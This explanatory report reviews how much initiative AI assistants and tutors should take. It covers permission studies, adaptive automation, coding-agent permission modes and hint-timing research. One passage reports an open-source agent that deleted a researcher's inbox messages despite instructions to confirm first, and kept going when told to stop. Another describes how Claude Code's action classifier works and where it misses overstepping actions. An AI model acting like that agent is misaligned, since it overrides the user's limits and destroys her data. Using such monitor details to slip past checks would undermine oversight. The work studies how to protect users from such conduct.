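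Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, found larger differences between kinds of work. They asked 448 Microsoft developers to describe in their own words where they did and didn't want AI, and sorted 1,535 answers into five levels of autonomy. The odds of accepting a higher level were 1.67 times as great for testing, review and security as for writing code. They were 0.42 times as great for design and planning, where mistakes are hard to reverse, and about a third as great for work such as mentoring, learning and communication. Developers who tolerated more risk accepted more autonomy.

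The two groups probably disagree about how much the task matters because they studied different tasks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked about activities within software development, while Choudhuri and colleagues included human relationships. In both studies, the person still mattered more than the kind of work. In the Microsoft data, task types, traits and attitudes to the task together explained 7% of the variation, and adding each developer's general tendency raised this to 49%. The level of initiative users want probably differs more between filing email and paying bills than between testing and documentation, so an assistant for everyday life should allow for bigger offsets between tasks than a coding agent.

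### Predicting permission to share data

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual decisions across domains. They built a website where people trained an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, such as retrieving tax details, participants saw which tool would handle it and what data the tool would receive. They then chose whether the assistant could share that data, answering "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". The study used answers from 203 people, covering entertainment, health and fitness, smart homes, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance.

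People's answers depended heavily on the domain. On average they chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment data and "never" for 2.9%, compared with 22.2% and 16.9% for financial data.

The prediction system combined a language model with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly before. The language model's input included the person's earlier decisions, age group, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy, along with the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering. The combination was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone.

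Most of the improvement came from the first few decisions. The researchers gave the system none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each person's available history. People had answered different numbers of requests with a firm "always" or "never", so the number of decisions in each fraction varied between people, and the ranges overlap.

| Requests in the person's history | Accuracy | Share of refused data that the system would have released |
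|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | about 82% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | about 84% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

(The two rounded accuracies are calculated from the system's error rates.) A request usually involved several pieces of data, so a history of one to four requests usually contains more decisions than requests.

These accuracies overstate how well the system did, because people allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. A system that always said yes would have been right 69.3% of the time, more often than this one was with no history. It would also have released everything people wanted to keep private, so the last column is a better guide to the harm. With a full history, the system would still have released about one in seven of the items people refused to share.

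The system makes fewer mistakes if it decides only when it is confident. If it made all of 1,000 decisions, it would get about 149 wrong. With a strict confidence cut-off, its accuracy rises to 94.4%, but it makes only 259 of the decisions, getting about 15 wrong, and leaves the other 741 to the user. Letting it decide everything may be better where mistakes do little harm, as in filing email. For payments, even 94.4% is below Tom's threshold of 97%.

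### Consistent people and variable people

Wu, Yang and colleagues also calculated how often each person allowed sharing in each domain and how much that rate varied between domains. The standard deviation was below 0.1 for 46.3% of people, so their rate was nearly the same in every domain, and below 0.2 for 73.4%. Someone who allowed 80% of sharing in half the domains and 100% in the other half would have a standard deviation of 0.1. For one user with a standard deviation of 0.01, the system's predictions were right 98.0% of the time.

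Another user, with a standard deviation of 0.43, generally allowed sharing for smart homes, travel and health but refused it for social life, finance and shopping. The system was right about this person 49.0% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The researchers suspect that when the history came mostly from the permissive domains, the system predicted permission in the others too, and that when it came mostly from the restrictive domains, the system predicted refusal everywhere. An assistant would make the same mistake with Tom if he trusts it with email but not with money.

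The test probably understates the problem. The researchers split each person's requests at random, so a prediction about someone's bank details could often draw on their other answers about finance. An assistant handling Tom's first bill has no earlier finance answers to draw on. Hiding all of a person's financial decisions and predicting them from the other seven domains would test transfer more directly.

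Permission to share data is also only a proxy for initiative. Tom may let an assistant give his card number to a shop and still want to approve each purchase. People also answered questions about an imaginary assistant, with no real data at risk. The biggest gap is that the prediction test left out more than half of all answers, those in which people said "yes" or "no" but wanted to be asked again next time, which is close to the *ask first* level. The system learned to tell "always" from "never", but an assistant choosing an initiative level most needs to know who wants to be asked.

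### Sharing some of what the assistant has learned

If each person has an average preferred level of initiative, with an offset for each task, the assistant should use what it learns from one task to estimate the level for others, without assuming the levels are the same. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The walking app pooled data across people in this way, and an assistant can do the same across one person's tasks.

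Suppose the average user wants the assistant to handle 70% of filing jobs and 30% of payments, and Tom wants it to handle 90% of his filing. He is 20 points above average. If the assistant carries over 0.28 of that, as the developers' ratings suggest, its starting estimate for his payments is about 36%. Say it gives this guess the weight of five reactions. Tom then welcomes the first six payments it proposes, and the estimate becomes

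(6 + 5 × 0.36) / (6 + 5) = 0.71.

Without any transfer the estimate would have been 0.68, so modest transfer from one other task makes little difference once Tom has reacted a few times. Full transfer would have a larger effect, mostly a harmful one. The assistant's estimate would start at 90%, and if Tom wanted no help with payments, he would have to refuse five times before it fell below 50%.

An assistant learns more from several tasks than from one, and it can also see whether the user is consistent. If it has watched Tom handle only email, it can't know whether he resembles the user it could predict 98% of the time or the one it could predict 49%. After he has reacted in three or four different domains, it can estimate how much his preferences vary and, if they vary a lot, apply less of what it learned in one domain to others.

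Transferring caution from one task to another can stop an assistant from offering help the user wants. If Ruth refuses all help with payments and the assistant concludes that she wants no help with anything, it may stop offering to file her mail. She would then have no offers to accept, so the assistant would get no feedback to correct its mistake. A refusal in one domain should therefore never lower the level elsewhere below *suggest*.

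### Grouping tasks by what could go wrong

Transfer also depends on which tasks the assistant treats as similar. Grouping tasks by application is convenient, but it puts filing an email, which Tom can undo in a second, with sending one, which he can't undo. Grouping by consequence puts filing an email with renaming a document, and sending an email with posting in a public channel.

In the permission study, people chose "always" for calendar data at almost the same rate in travel (43.9%) and at work (43.8%). Within travel, however, they chose it for only 17.8% of requests involving files stored online, which there meant documents such as passport scans and visa records. An assistant that considered the sensitivity of the data would catch this large difference, which it would miss if it knew only that a request concerned travel.

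An assistant might usefully group tasks by whether the user can undo the action in time and whether it spends money, reveals private information or is visible to other people. Paying the usual electricity bill and paying a new supplier would then belong to different groups, even though both are payments. Using more groups makes transfer safer but leaves fewer user reactions in each, so the assistant also needs partial pooling between groups.

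Even when tasks are grouped by their consequences, users differ in how much initiative they want. Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers gave AI less autonomy on tasks they identified with, and some wanted to write code themselves because they enjoyed it. The assistant has to learn these preferences from each user, because an estimate of the possible damage wouldn't reveal them.

### Going back to asking

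Even an assistant that pools well will meet cases unlike any in its record. The safe response is to drop to *ask first* when it has seen few similar cases from this user, or when a mistake would do so much harm that its confidence doesn't reach the threshold. Tom's assistant could still file a strange newsletter, because misfiling one would do little harm, but it should ask before paying an invoice from an unknown company, even after months of correct payments to his usual ones.

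In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want questions about ambiguous instructions (66%, compared with 40% of the others). People seem to want questions at the points where they have seen an agent go wrong, so an assistant could use a person's past interventions as a clue to where they want it to stop and ask.

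Wu, Yang and colleagues suggest setting the confidence cut-off separately for each user or domain, and leaving out the kinds of data people disagree about most, such as payment details. The system was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time, and it refused 87.5% of the sharing that people would have allowed. A system that errs in this direction would keep Tom's money safe but deny him most of the help he wanted. Asking him does less harm than refusing, and each answer gives the assistant evidence about payments, which it lacked when it had only his email to go on.

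## User settings and levels inferred by the system

Tom could choose a level for handling his bills from a menu, which would save his assistant weeks of guessing. Engineers argued about who should make this kind of choice long before AI assistants existed, because pilots, drone operators and nuclear plant crews all work with machines that can do more or less of the job. Human-factors researchers call a system adaptable if the person changes how much the machine does, and adaptive if the machine can also make the change.

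A settings menu is adaptable automation, and an assistant that speaks up less after a run of dismissals is adaptive. The match isn't exact, because older adaptive systems mostly reacted to current conditions, for instance by taking over a task when the operator's performance slipped. Studies of those systems help settle whether the user or the system should make changes, but they are less useful for judging how well a machine can learn a person's preferences.

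### Comparisons of adaptable and adaptive systems

O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe the trade-off in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator. If people have to request help, they must do so when they are already busy, and they sometimes skip it to save effort. If the machine decides, nobody has to ask, but the change in automation can distract or disorient the operator.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues measured the effort of requesting automation in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Participants did three tasks at once, one of which, a tracking task, could run automatically. In one experiment, half of them pressed a button to automate it for ten seconds at a time. Each of the others got the same schedule of switches as one of the button-pressers, with no control over it. The button-pressers did worse on one of the other tasks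 and reported a higher workload. Because the schedules matched, the difference came from having to decide when to automate. In a companion experiment, the system switched the automation based on the participant's brain waves. The only significant difference between this system and the button was that people with the button reported more workload. Deciding every few seconds is an extreme case, though, and a menu opened once a month takes far less attention.

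Choosing the level of automation can also help users. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a simulation in which people supervised several drones. When they chose how much of an image-checking task to automate, they were slightly slower at it than when the system adjusted the automation to their performance. But they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere, perhaps because choosing kept them alert. Highly extraverted people picked a level at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people picked one at which it waited for their consent.

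A system's choice of setting can work better than the user's. In *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022) put 24 people in a driving simulator with a slow and a quick steering setting. In one condition, the car switched between them at fixed places on the road. In another, the driver switched with a button, and a dashboard arrow gave advice based on the same places. On curves, people kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car did the switching. Some drivers with the button had left the wrong setting on, one of them through all the curves.

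Even so, 13 of the 24 said they would rather switch for themselves. Twelve people ranked the automatic system first among the four in the study, but ten ranked it third or fourth. Nine ranked the button first, and only four ranked it third or fourth. The researchers had also picked the car's switching points by hand, an advantage a learning assistant won't have. Melman and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which automatic switching raised people's workload, possibly because the trigger wasn't sensitive enough in one and people found it confusing or inappropriate in the other.

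*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Trust held up better when people could see each change and quickly reverse it, while hidden or badly timed changes could erode it. Automatic switching therefore tends to give better performance when its trigger is good, but a large minority of users may still dislike it.

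### The controls in current assistants

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during the work, and 14 accepted written rules or instructions. Coding agents are the clearest examples of these options because they run commands that can do serious damage.

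An approval can cover one action or every later action of the same kind, while a mode changes the default for all actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its coding agent Claude Code has a Manual mode, in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Users can switch modes mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users on July 10.

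According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system allows file reads, actions that match the user's own always-allow rules, and edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later. A classifier judges all other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

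Most of the classifier's instructions are the same for everyone, including those for deciding whether the user has authorised something. Users can edit three parts, which set what to trust, what to block and what to exempt. Users' standing rules still apply in auto mode, except those that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to use the command line. Claude Code drops these because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

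A mode can also override a request for caution. A developer using Anthropic's toolkit can mark a tool "always ask", which prevents any allow rule from approving it. But according to Anthropic, auto mode can still approve the tool before the developer's own check runs.

OpenAI gives its coding agent Codex two layers of control. A sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write files, and an approval policy determines when it must ask for permission. Users can let an automated reviewer handle requests to go beyond the sandbox, but OpenAI still sends some decisions straight to the user, such as whether the agent may operate another application on the computer. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that an organisation can also limit which sandbox modes its staff may choose.

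Preference notes are the loosest control. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and the code editor Cursor has a similar one, where a user can write "ask me before deleting anything". Wang, Li and Tian point out that such a note works only if the model follows it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

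All of these controls can differ between users, but mostly because the users set them differently.

| Control | How it differs between users | Whether it learns from their reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Standing approval | The user grants it | No |
| Mode | The user or an organisation picks it | No |
| Sandbox | The user or an organisation sets it | No |
| Automated review in Claude Code | The user can edit three parts | No, but the classifier looks for consent in the current session |
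| Preference note | The user writes it | Only if the assistant also updates the notes, as PAHF does |

The classifier comes closest to inference when it looks for the user's consent. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said or approved for permission. For instance, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history, and approving an action once doesn't authorise it in future. The system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

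### An experiment with user-written rules

Yan tested whether rules that people write in advance protect them better. In the study, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to arranging a trip. Eleven actions were part of the assistant's assigned job. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading the person's bank transactions, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the person was travelling.

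People in an approval group allowed or refused every action. In a review group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven that overstepped. People in a rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

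| | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overstepping actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overstepping than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its 14.5-point difference from the review group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules removed about seven of the 18 prompts but didn't reliably save time. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, but the data are compatible with anything from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

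The rules protected people poorly because most of them only told the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. They then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions that came up. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category overstepped the job, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the job needed. Only ten of the 35 chose "never" for that category, though they couldn't know in advance what the rule would cover.

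The rules group's approval rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. That can't explain the difference in blocking, because the blocking figures include everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan's data don't show why people who had written rules were more willing to approve. They may have assumed that a request that got past their own rules was probably fine. That would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that people checked recommendations less carefully after answering questions about their preferences.

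Yan assigned only the first participants at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. Among the earlier participants, the gap between the rules and approval groups was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The day was also simulated, so no real money or mail was at risk.

The measure counts every action outside the assigned job as overstepping, even if the person was glad of it. In the approval group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many of them presumably thought it a good idea. The experiment shows that the rules were a weaker barrier, but people may not have had a worse day as a result. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between them, so that feeling is a poor measure of how much a design restrains an assistant.

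### Arguments for settings and for inference

The main advantage of a setting is that the user can read it. If Ruth has chosen "never cancel client meetings", she knows what the assistant will do, and she doesn't have to teach it by dismissing a dozen suggestions. A program can enforce some settings exactly, such as a rule that the assistant may write only to one folder.

Rules in everyday language are less exact, because a model has to decide which actions they cover. Yan also built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it.

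Settings are also coarse. In Yan's scripted day, the traveller needed a $35 ride to the airport but hadn't asked for the $12 travel insurance or the $25 lounge pass. Allowing all spending would let the extras through, and forbidding it would leave the traveller without a ride. A $30 spending limit would be worse than either, since it would block the ride and permit the extras. The assistant should buy only what is part of the job, and a settings menu can't list those purchases in advance.

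People seldom go back to their settings, perhaps because of the effort involved. O'Hara and Higgins describe operators who skip a change for this reason, and a user who needs a different level because they are busy may not have time to look for the menu. Wang, Li and Tian note that boundaries set at the start of a session don't adapt as the work changes, and that each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, with no systematic way to narrow it again.

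When the system infers the level, users don't have to choose it from a menu. Inference can also make finer distinctions, as Coco did when it learned which kinds of writing its user wanted help with. But users can't see why the level changed, and it can be hard to tell whether the inference helps. Ruff and Calhoun found that people did better when a system adapted the level of automation to their performance than when the level stayed fixed. In a later experiment with 24 people, though, participants did about as well when the level changed on a timer as when it adapted to their performance. The change itself may have kept people alert, whether or not it suited them.

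An inferred level can also overrule a stated wish. Before Yan's participants began the simulated day, they answered questions about actions similar to those they would later encounter. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later prompted to approve a similar action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of these they approved it. A system that learned from approvals would treat all 24 as changes of mind, but some participants may have approved without thinking.

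Users may not welcome an inference even when it is correct. O'Hara and Higgins report research suggesting that operators accept a machine that steps in when they have failed to act, but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. Ruth would probably forgive an assistant that reminded her about the dentist, but not one that decided she no longer meant her rule about clients.

### Learning inside limits

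Many people seem to want the system to infer the right level and also to let them control it. In *Designing Adaptive Affective Chatbots for Online Learning* (2026), 25 learners saw three prototypes of a study chatbot that adjusts its emotional support. Eleven preferred the version in which the system suggested changes and the learner controlled them, eight preferred full automation, and six preferred to make the changes themselves. In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026), most participants wanted an AI system's guidance to adapt to their expertise automatically, but they also wanted to control how it did so. One group designed a setting for experience level, with like and dislike buttons to refine it. These preferences are about designs, and people might change them after a month's use.

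One way to combine user settings with inferred levels is to treat the settings as limits. The user decides which initiative levels the assistant may use for each kind of task, and the assistant uses what it has learned to choose the permitted level with the highest expected value.

Suppose Ruth has told her assistant to ask before sending any mail, and the assistant puts the probability that she wants a certain reply sent at 0.97. With the values used earlier for her, acting would be worth 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 3 = 0.88 and asking would be worth 0.97 × 0.8 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.76. Without her instruction the assistant would send the reply, so following it makes the expected value 0.12 lower. But if the true probability is 0.6, acting would be worth −0.6 and asking 0.28, so asking is better by 0.88. The instruction is worth having if the assistant is that badly wrong more than about 12% of the time.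 For filing newsletters, where a mistake does little harm, the same instruction would seldom be worth having.

Limits can also set a minimum. Ruth might require the assistant to always tell her about a clash with a medical appointment, no matter how many calendar warnings she has dismissed. This protects her against one-sided feedback, because the assistant can't learn to stop warning her about these clashes.

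The part of the system that learns must not be able to change or override a limit. In Codex, the reviewer can work within boundaries set by an organisation, although it applies a common policy and doesn't learn one person's wishes. Basich and colleagues' self-driving car explores only the levels that its driver has permitted. A note in the model's instructions doesn't qualify as a limit, because the model can ignore it. The confidence thresholds in Maes's agents don't qualify either, because an agent that is confident enough could still take an action that the user would have forbidden outright.

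When people set limits, they usually choose "ask" for almost everything, and Yan's results show how learning could fix this. Yan suggests that the system look for patterns in the user's answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as sending messages to one frequent recipient without asking while still checking before writing to anyone new. Before the user picks "ask", the interface could also estimate how many questions the rule will produce. For actions that the user can reverse, the assistant could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. This falls between *ask first* and *act and report*, and it resembles the veto that the extraverted drone operators preferred.

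### Showing the user a disagreement

Under this arrangement, a user's setting and behaviour will sometimes point in different directions. Suppose Ruth's rule is still that the assistant must ask before sending mail. She has approved the last 30 replies to colleagues about meeting times without changing a word, but has rewritten four of the last six replies to clients. The assistant should keep following the rule and, at a quiet moment, show her something like this:

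"You asked me to check before sending any mail. You approved my last 30 replies to colleagues about meeting times without changes. Should I send replies like these without asking? I would still ask before sending anything to clients."

A message proposing a change to a user's rule should state the rule, then the evidence against it, then a change no wider than that evidence supports. The user should be able to accept the change, refuse it or try it for a week. If she refuses, the assistant should record that as an explicit preference and not repeat the proposal a few days later. Refusals will be common, judging by how PrefMiner's users responded to its proposed rules.

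When a user's behaviour suggests they want less initiative, the assistant can act on it sooner. If Ruth permits automatic filing but has moved three of the last five newsletters back, the assistant can start asking about newsletters at once, because asking is already within her limits. It should still tell her about the change, since she may otherwise think the setting has stopped working. Tom has forbidden questions about filing, so asking him would break his rule. The assistant could instead leave the doubtful messages in his inbox and raise the matter once, the next time he opens the settings or mentions filing.

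The level shouldn't change with every small change in the evidence. O'Hara and Higgins warn that a system whose measurements drift back and forth across a threshold could change its behaviour every few seconds. Using two thresholds with a gap between them prevents this. For example, if Ruth reverses more than 30% of its filing decisions, the assistant might start asking before it files, and go back to filing without asking only when she would have reversed fewer than 10%.

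People also miss changes that appear only as a small indicator. According to O'Hara and Higgins, operators often don't know that an automated system has changed modes. An assistant should therefore announce a new level in words when it first applies, with a button to return to the previous one. There is little reason to add a setting for how much the assistant explains, because Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that operators who could choose how much the system revealed about itself did not use it more accurately than operators with a fixed amount.

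The display should also separate what the user said from what the assistant inferred. Ruth, for example, might say in March that the assistant must never read her private messages, then approve two requests to read them in June. A line stating "private messages: allowed" would report a general preference she never expressed. "You said never in March, and allowed it twice in June" is accurate and lets her say whether June was an exception.

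## Tutoring systems that decide when to help

A user's settings and reactions show what the user wants, which is usually enough for a work assistant to decide how much to help. A tutoring program also has to teach. A statistics student may welcome every hint the program offers and still fail the exam, so the student's approval is a poor guide to how much the program should help.

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes both sides. Help saves time and reduces frustration, but it can lead to shallow learning and weaken the motivation to work things out alone. Withholding help makes students do the work that teaches them, but those who are stuck get frustrated and waste time.

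Horvitz's decision rule can express the dilemma if p is the probability that Tom will get the next step wrong on his own. Suppose he gains 1 from a hint he needs and loses 1 to the distraction of a needless hint. The program should then step in when p exceeds 0.5. But a needless hint also deprives him of practice. If that practice is worth 1, the loss rises to 2 and the threshold to 2/3. Tom notices the distraction but not the lost practice, so the program can't use his reactions to learn what the practice is worth and has to test him instead.

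### Students who ask too little or too much

When a tutoring program helps only on request, some students don't ask even when they are stuck, which researchers call help avoidance. Others ask when they could manage alone, which researchers call help abuse. These students may click quickly through increasingly specific hints until the last one gives the answer.

Maniktala and colleagues found signs of both in Deep Thought, a program in which university students practise logic proofs. Before each step, a model predicted whether the student was about to go astray. Among 45 students who got hints only on request, the model predicted trouble at 2,296 steps, and the students asked for a hint at 278 of them (12%). They also asked at 370 steps where it predicted none. Some of those 370 requests were probably sensible, because the model makes mistakes.

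Hints on request don't reliably improve learning either. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes a 1995 experiment with the Cognitive Tutor, a program that moves students on when it estimates they have mastered a skill. Students who could request hints finished the lesson faster than those who couldn't, but the researchers detected no effect on learning. *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (Maniktala, Chi and Barnes, 2022) reports that some studies found students learn more from hints they request, while others found they learn more from hints the program offers.

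### Estimating what a student knows

A program that offers hints unasked needs an estimate of p. One common method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and updates the probability after each answer. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.4 that Tom can find a median. If he knows how, he still slips and answers wrongly 10% of the time. If he doesn't, he guesses correctly 20% of the time. When he gets a question right, the probability that he knows the skill becomes

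(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The program also allows a 0.1 chance that the practice taught him the skill if he didn't already know it:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.08, or 0.17 after the allowance for learning.

The program can use these estimates to decide when to help. Before Tom has answered anything, the chance that he gets a question wrong is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 0.52. If the program offers a hint whenever this chance is above 0.5, it will offer one before he has tried. With a threshold of 2/3, it waits. If he then answers wrongly, the chance that he gets the next question wrong rises to 0.68, and the program offers a hint.

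An answer that follows a hint is weaker evidence of whether the student knows the skill. If the hint lets a student who doesn't know the skill answer correctly 70% of the time, a correct answer raises the estimated probability that the student knows it only from 0.4 to 0.46. Maniktala, Chi and Barnes report that early knowledge-tracing models mostly ignored hints or counted a hinted answer as wrong. In this example, ignoring the hint would give 0.75, and counting the answer as wrong would give 0.08.

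The amount of help that teaches students the most can also differ from the amount that would get the task done. In Ueno and Miyazawa's study of a programming tutor, cited by Maniktala and colleagues, students learned most when the program gave just enough help for them to have a 50% chance of success. A work assistant would need to give more help than that, because its user wants the task done.

### Predicting which step will go wrong

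Knowledge tracing suits questions with one right answer, but a logic proof can have many correct solutions. Maniktala and colleagues therefore judged each step by its speed and where it led. Deep Thought scores every unfinished proof by how earlier students fared from the same point, giving higher scores to points that tended to lead to short proofs. A step is efficient if it leaves the proof with a score at least as high as at the start of the problem. It is slow if it takes longer than about three quarters of earlier steps on that problem.

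| | Quick step | Slow step |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | No help needed | No help needed |
| Inefficient | No help after one such step, help if another follows | Help needed |

The allowance for one quick, inefficient step leaves students room to guess, check the result and change course.

The HelpNeed predictor, trained on data from 437 students, uses these categories to predict each step before the student takes it. If it predicts trouble, Deep Thought suggests a statement to derive next. The student still has to work out which rule and earlier lines produce it.

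Among students who got hints only on request, the predictor expected trouble at 2,018 steps they worked without a hint, and 1,257 of those steps went badly, a precision of 0.62. It forecast 79% of all the unaided steps that went badly, which is its recall. An office assistant can rarely calculate its recall, because its one-sided feedback doesn't show when it should have spoken. Deep Thought can calculate it because the student's next step shows whether staying silent was a mistake.

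The researchers then ran a trial in a university course that assigned Deep Thought as homework. Of 123 students, 70 received hints when the predictor forecast trouble and 53 received them only on request. The assignment ended with five harder problems without hints, and 111 of the students completed the assignment.

The 66 students who finished in the group with automatic hints took 18 minutes over the final problems, compared with 29 minutes for the 45 who finished in the other group, a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. They also wrote shorter proofs, a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations, but this result is less certain because the reported p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The two groups applied the rules with about the same accuracy.

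The students with automatic hints received 34 hints on average, and the others 14, so the benefit may have come from the number of hints rather than their timing. The researchers had no comparison group that received as many hints at random moments. Instead, they looked at earlier semesters in which Deep Thought had offered hints at random, and found that students who received more hints took longer on the final problems. But students who take more steps receive more hints when the steps are chosen at random, and those students may have been slower anyway.

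Following a hint also made students' proofs look more expert, so the predictor sometimes wrongly predicted that they could manage the next step alone. Among students with automatic hints, 12.5% of steps went badly after the predictor had predicted no trouble and no hint was given, compared with 5.6% among the others. In the 2022 study, Maniktala, Chi and Barnes changed the predictor to account for the hints a student had used. Students with the new version finished their training in about 20% less time (roughly half an hour) than a group without automatic hints and did better on the final problems.

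### Learning which help works

A program can also learn from the results of its help, without any theory of what students need. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit, did this in its online science courses. When a student answers a practice question wrongly, the program shows one of several expert-written aids, such as a hint or definitions of key words, and the student tries again.

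Using data from one million students, the researchers estimated the effects of about 43,000 aids. They then trained the program to pick the aid that worked best for each question, using a multi-armed bandit, a method that tests several options and increasingly picks the most successful. In 166,000 live practice sessions, students did significantly better with aids chosen this way than with random ones. A smaller experiment by Prihar and colleagues, with an average of 6.5 observations per aid, had found that a bandit did only slightly better than chance.

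Choosing an aid for each student based on features such as ability and response time added little. For some questions the best aid varied from student to student, but often by too little for individual choices to beat one good choice for everyone.

The aid that helped students most on their second try was not always the best one for later questions, so a program rewarded only when the student's next answer is correct would sometimes pick an aid that teaches less.

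The CK-12 program always helps after a wrong answer, so it learns what help to give but not whether to give any. A program can also learn whether to help through reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) describes a guide for children that responds to each message with a hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement or a bare acknowledgement. The guide helped weaker children most. The comparison group had no guide or hints, so the study can't show whether the learned choices were better than giving every child a hint.

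Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, trained a program to decide when students could start using a chatbot. Its reward drew on theories of learning, including productive failure, the idea that struggling with a problem first prepares people to learn from an explanation. In a laboratory study of reading comprehension with 105 students, those whose access was timed by the program scored higher on a later test and judged their own performance more accurately than those with unrestricted access. Timed access may have reduced errors and time on the task compared with having no chatbot, but the researchers call those comparisons exploratory.

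### When students approve of the wrong help

An unrestricted chatbot can harm students' learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two mathematics tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

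The researchers randomly assigned about 50 classes to one of the tutors or to books and notes alone. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with whatever help their class had, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The table shows the average scores, from 0 to 1, that the researchers' estimates imply.

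| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with help | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Exam without help | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. That estimate is precise enough to make an exam gain of more than about 7% unlikely, so even GPT Tutor, the more careful of the two, mostly helped students do the practice exercises.

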